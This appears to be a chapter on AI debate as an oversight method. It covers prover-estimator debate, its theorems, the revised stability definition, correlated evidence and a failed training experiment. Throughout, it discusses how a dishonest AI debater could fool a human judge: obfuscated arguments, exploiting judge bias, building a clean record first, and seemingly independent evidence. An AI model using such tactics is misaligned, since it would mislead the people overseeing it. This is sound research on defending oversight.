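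## Scoring by an opponent's probability estimates

In the debates described so far, an opponent has to point to the step it thinks is false, which nobody can do with an obfuscated argument. In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a debate without that requirement in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. A second system, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. If the estimator knows that an argument contains a mistake but not where, it can spread its doubt across the subclaims.

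### How the game goes

The prover first answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four stages:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, conditional on the ones before it.
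3. A consistency check works out what these new probabilities imply about the current claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure. If the two differ in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If they differ in the other direction, it loses that amount. If it said "about right", it gains and loses nothing.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

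The claim reached after a fixed number of rounds is a leaf. The prover again says whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high, and a human judge rules the leaf true (1) or false (0). The prover gains or loses the difference between the ruling and the probability. It also receives an opening reward proportional to the probability the estimator first gave the prover's answer. The game is zero-sum between the prover and the estimator.

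Later stages have more weight than earlier ones. Suppose a claim is true if at least two of three documents are genuine. All three are genuine, and the prover correctly answers yes. The prover splits the claim once, into one subclaim per document, and the judge then inspects one document. For this kind of claim, each stage has 1.5 times the weight of the one before, so the opening reward has a weight of 0.444, the consistency check 0.667 and the ruling 1. The table shows the prover's average rewards against three estimators.

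| What the estimator says | Opening payment | Consistency check | Ruling | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is certain, and so is each document | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| The claim is 20% likely, but each document is certainly genuine | 0.089 | 0.533 | 0 | 0.622 |
| The claim is 20% likely, each document is 46.7% likely to be genuine, and fakes come in pairs | 0.089 | 0 | 0.533 | 0.622 |

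The honest estimator loses least. The last estimator passed the check because its figures were consistent, but the judge then found that a document it had called probably fake was genuine. Its error was 80 percentage points for the claim and only 53 for each document, and the extra weight on the ruling exactly offset this difference. With equal weights, a dishonest estimator would lose less by keeping its false estimates consistent, and over many rounds it could reduce its loss to almost zero.

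### One false subclaim in ten

Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither side can tell which.

The estimator can avoid guessing by giving the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true, and adding that exactly one subclaim is false, as in the lottery with ten tickets. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the check. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and say whether 90 percent is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten, when the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero.

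With q subclaims, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false, and the same calculation applies. Hiding the mistake more deeply doesn't help the prover either, because if it splits its chosen subclaim into ten more, the estimator can give each of those a 1 percent chance of being false. The prover can gain only if it knows something about the subclaims that the estimator doesn't.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the method in a forum post, a reader asked about that case. Irving replied that the two systems are supposed to have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that the estimator can be allowed to see the prover's reasoning. If the prover is a much stronger model, the guarantee fails. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 conference paper, objects that it may be unrealistic to assume that the debaters have equal ability or that one of them is truthful, and studies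 proofs by a single AI system instead.

### What the theorems establish

The first of the two main results, called soundness, limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any prover strategy, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can hold the prover's average reward to a fixed amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. In the example of the three documents, the fixed amount is 0.444. If every question had that form, a prover that answered 75 percent of them correctly would earn at most 0.333 on average, plus the small error.

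The second result, completeness, is that an honest prover can earn at least the fixed amount against any estimator, however powerful. This requires that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it uses, and that its way of splitting claims is stable, so that small errors about the subclaims have only a limited effect on the main claim.

Together, the results mean that a prover trained to maximise its reward should learn to answer nearly all questions correctly, if it can find suitable arguments. Its average reward would also show whether training had worked, since an average well below the fixed amount would suggest a problem. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a prover still gains little from an unstable argument for a falsehood.

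The soundness theorem proves that a good estimator of modest size exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one. The proof starts with an estimator that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely, then corrects its estimates slightly whenever the prover could tell them from the truth on average. The number of corrections is limited even if the subclaims are too hard for anyone to answer, but each correction requires knowing the true answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that nobody can run this procedure and relies on training to find a good estimator.

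The bound stays modest only if each split produces few subclaims, because with q subclaims it contains the factor 2^(3q). This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so a ten-step argument would have to be split a few steps at a time.

The theorems also concern averages over many questions, so a judge can't use them to decide which side is right in a particular debate. And they assume the judge's rulings are correct. A commenter on the announcement asked what would happen if people always rated unpleasant claims as improbable. The prover could then word its subclaims to exploit the bias, and the estimator would have to contradict either the judge or itself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue, and said it could make the underlying argument unsafe before the rules of debate applied.

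### Testing an argument for stability

The 2025 version tests stability using an estimator whose conditional probabilities are each off by at most ε. A split is stable if these errors change the probability of the main claim by at most ρε. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so if ε is 0.1, the error in the main claim can be at most 0.05. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the same figures informally, saying that someone who believes each subclaim with 90 percent probability should believe the main claim with about 95 percent probability.

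The ten-step argument fails. If all ten steps are true and the estimator gives each one 90 percent, the implied probability of the conclusion is 0.349, an error of 0.651. If the claim instead follows from any two of three independent pieces of evidence, each also given 90 percent, the earlier formula for a majority of three gives an error of 0.028, which passes.

An argument that needs all ten steps can also pass if enough independent evidence supports each step and a majority vote decides it.

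| Argument, with an error of 0.1 on each piece of evidence | Error in the main claim | At most 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten required steps | 0.651 | No |
| Majority of three | 0.028 | Yes |
| Ten required steps, each a majority of three | 0.247 | No |
| Ten required steps, each a majority of five | 0.082 | No |
| Ten required steps, each a majority of seven | 0.027 | Yes |

No plain chain can pass the test, regardless of its length or how small its errors are. Even a single required step transmits its whole error, but the test allows only half. The completeness theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a correct proof in which every line matters.

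### The 2026 revision

A revised version of the paper, from July 2026, reports that the main theorem of the 2025 version contained an error. It replaces the definition of stability. The old test assumed that the estimator's doubt about one subclaim stayed small even after others had turned out false. The new one lets the doubts be related in any way. It requires that

if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε,

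for every ε and every way in which the errors might go together. A split with a smaller ρ is more stable, and ρ no longer has to be below 1.

For ten required steps, ρ is 10. An estimator that assigns each step only a 0.1 probability of being false can also assign probability 1 to exactly one of them being false, which makes the conclusion certainly false. For a majority of three true subclaims, ρ is 1.5. If each subclaim has a 0.1 probability of being false and they are false only in pairs, the majority fails 15 percent of the time. The error of 0.1 that shrank to 0.028 under the old definition can grow to 0.15 under the new one. This is also why the weights in the document example grew by a factor of 1.5.

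The definition no longer rules out a long chain, but the reward that the theorem guarantees the honest prover for one is now very small. It is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. For example, two true arguments could each have 729 leaves if every claim is split into three, six times over.

| | All three subclaims needed | Any two of three enough |
|---|---|---|
| ρ at each split | 3 | 1.5 |
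| Honest prover's guaranteed reward | 1/2,187 | about 1/17 |

The guaranteed reward for the chain is 128 times smaller. For so small a reward to affect training, the error allowed in the soundness theorem has to shrink by the same factor. The bound on the estimator's size grows with the square of that factor, so it becomes about 16,000 times larger. With a reward of 1/2,187, the prover might as well have the judge check all 729 leaves.

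### Whether this solves the original problem

Barnes admired the mathematics of the 2025 version but thought its title "a bit misleading". She had always seen the problem as completeness. A judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she and Christiano wanted a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones with the same structure. She didn't think the new method solved the examples in their original report. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps.

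Irving agreed with her overall assessment. The announcement had already said that the result did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, told her he expected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised they were only a problem for completeness, and that the new work should change a good deal for them. He asked whether her worry was instead that the proof shows only that a small estimator exists, which might be too weak to matter in practice.

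Barnes is right about the original problem. The proof that a primality test is reliable and the argument for the false claim that RSA-2048 has no factors both depend on every step, and neither gives the prover a high score. But the method still improves on rejecting all long arguments. Nobody has to recognise an obfuscated argument or decide how long is too long, because such arguments score poorly. An honest prover also has a reason to look for an argument that depends less on each step.

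Irving listed three requirements for such an argument: it must be stable, it must be compact, and the prover must be able to answer all its subclaims. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem so that any single error spreads across a huge number of places, where a few random checks would find it. This would make almost any argument stable, but the third requirement rules it out because the debaters would be unable to answer the questions it produced.

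### Evidence that only looks independent

The 2025 version included a theorem that voting can turn any argument people could check step by step into a stable one, if enough independent evidence bears on every question a judge might have to answer. The method comes from John von Neumann, who used it in 1956 to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts. It needs a great deal of evidence because there is a vote at every level. With three levels of voting and seven inputs to each vote, each basic question would need 343 independent pieces of evidence. The revised version leaves this theorem out.

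The paper had warned that asking the judge about each piece of evidence separately cannot establish that the pieces are independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that 101 medical studies all used the same faulty blood test, which would make them all wrong, and that they have no other source of error. Each study looks exactly as reliable as an independent study with a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Yet the majority is also wrong 10 percent of the time, and adding another thousand studies that used the same test does not change that.

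The majority can be wrong more often than in this case, which the post's author calls the worst. If the shared fault ruins just over half of the studies at a time, it can occur nearly twice as often without making any single study less reliable, and the majority is then wrong nearly 20 percent of the time.

Much weaker connections also limit how much more evidence helps. If the errors of every pair of studies have a correlation of 0.01, averaging any number of them is no more precise than averaging 100 independent studies. Few judges would notice a correlation that small. The post suggests estimating it from a prover's past debates, but concedes that a patient prover could build a clean record first. Evidence from a single prover, or from several similar models, is especially likely to contain the same errors.

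Brown-Cohen and Irving regard this as an open question that experiments could address by testing whether a person given three pieces of evidence for a claim can say if they are independent. Pfau proposed a harder test. The debaters see a textbook proof, and the judge, who doesn't see it, has to decide whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the debate depends on which proof seems more natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence would look like in that case.

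### A simpler game with the same limit

In October 2026 Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a protocol that uses the revised definition of stability but needs no probability estimates. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the split is too sensitive, meaning its ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how much each matters, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

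If the first debater's answer is false, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of being another false answer. When two-thirds of a large set of papers support a claim that needs a majority, ρ is 4. With three levels of such splits, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, so 191 debates are enough to expose it with 95 percent probability. If each split involved 99 papers, checking every leaf would take 970,299 rulings.

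This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and because honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how the argument fits together. But if the agreed limit is below 10, a debater who offers a true ten-step chain in one split loses immediately. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because an argument that depends on many uncertain human judgments all being right deserves suspicion.

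They also prove that no rules of this kind could do much better. An argument that splits into ten required subclaims at each of three levels has 1,000 different leaves. To reach the right verdict at least 90 percent of the time, whether the argument is sound or not, the judge and an honest opponent together need answers to at least 800 of them. For three levels with a ρ of 4, the minimum is 52 leaves.

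The proof assumes that the only way to learn what a human judge would say about a leaf is to ask. Other kinds of proof avoid such limits by using the internal structure of a computation, but nobody can inspect human judgment that way. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the first debater. Barnes similarly hopes for rules that detect when debaters would know which part of an argument is flawed.

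### Small models that did not learn the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate concerned the claim that a particular answer was correct. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

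Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question in each. After every round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict. After every fifth round, they trained the prover with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours the better of several attempts. They updated the estimator more often than the prover, following Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, who wanted the prover to face a strong opponent at each of its own updates.

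Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover earned a mostly negative average reward and hardly changed from its starting version. Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, but their rewards stayed near zero. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

In a sample debate that illustrates the failure, the three-billion-parameter model's prover made subclaims that had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, although it could read the passage. In runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and the records showed these failures as perfect Brier scores of zero. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* had suggested more robust ways to get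 probabilities, such as sampling a model's answer many times.

The setup differed from the theory in several respects:

| In the theory | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| The estimator's reward is the opposite of the prover's | Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts |
| The judge rules only on the final leaf | The judge's verdicts on subclaims also guided training |
| An honest prover uses stable arguments and can answer every subclaim | Nothing checked that the subclaims were stable, answerable or even relevant |

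Guan and Hou accounted for stability by checking each leaf several times and taking a majority vote. This reduces the judge's random mistakes, but it doesn't make the argument above the leaf more stable, and repeated checks may share the same error.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because rules that reward honesty in theory need not produce it when models learn by small adjustments. The soundness proof is consistent with this, since it doesn't show how to find a good estimator. But their experiment can't distinguish that explanation from simpler ones. They themselves list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts as likely contributors, and a prover that can't write a relevant subclaim would fail under almost any rules. They also describe two comparison methods, answering directly and ordinary debate, but don't give accuracy figures for either.

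The result therefore provides little evidence about the much stronger models now available. Google DeepMind's experiments with a solver and a critic show that a more capable model can improve through debate training, though under different rules. Guan and Hou also did not test obfuscated arguments, because their debates were short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws. They recommend first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate, and only then testing deep arguments that contain a known mistake.
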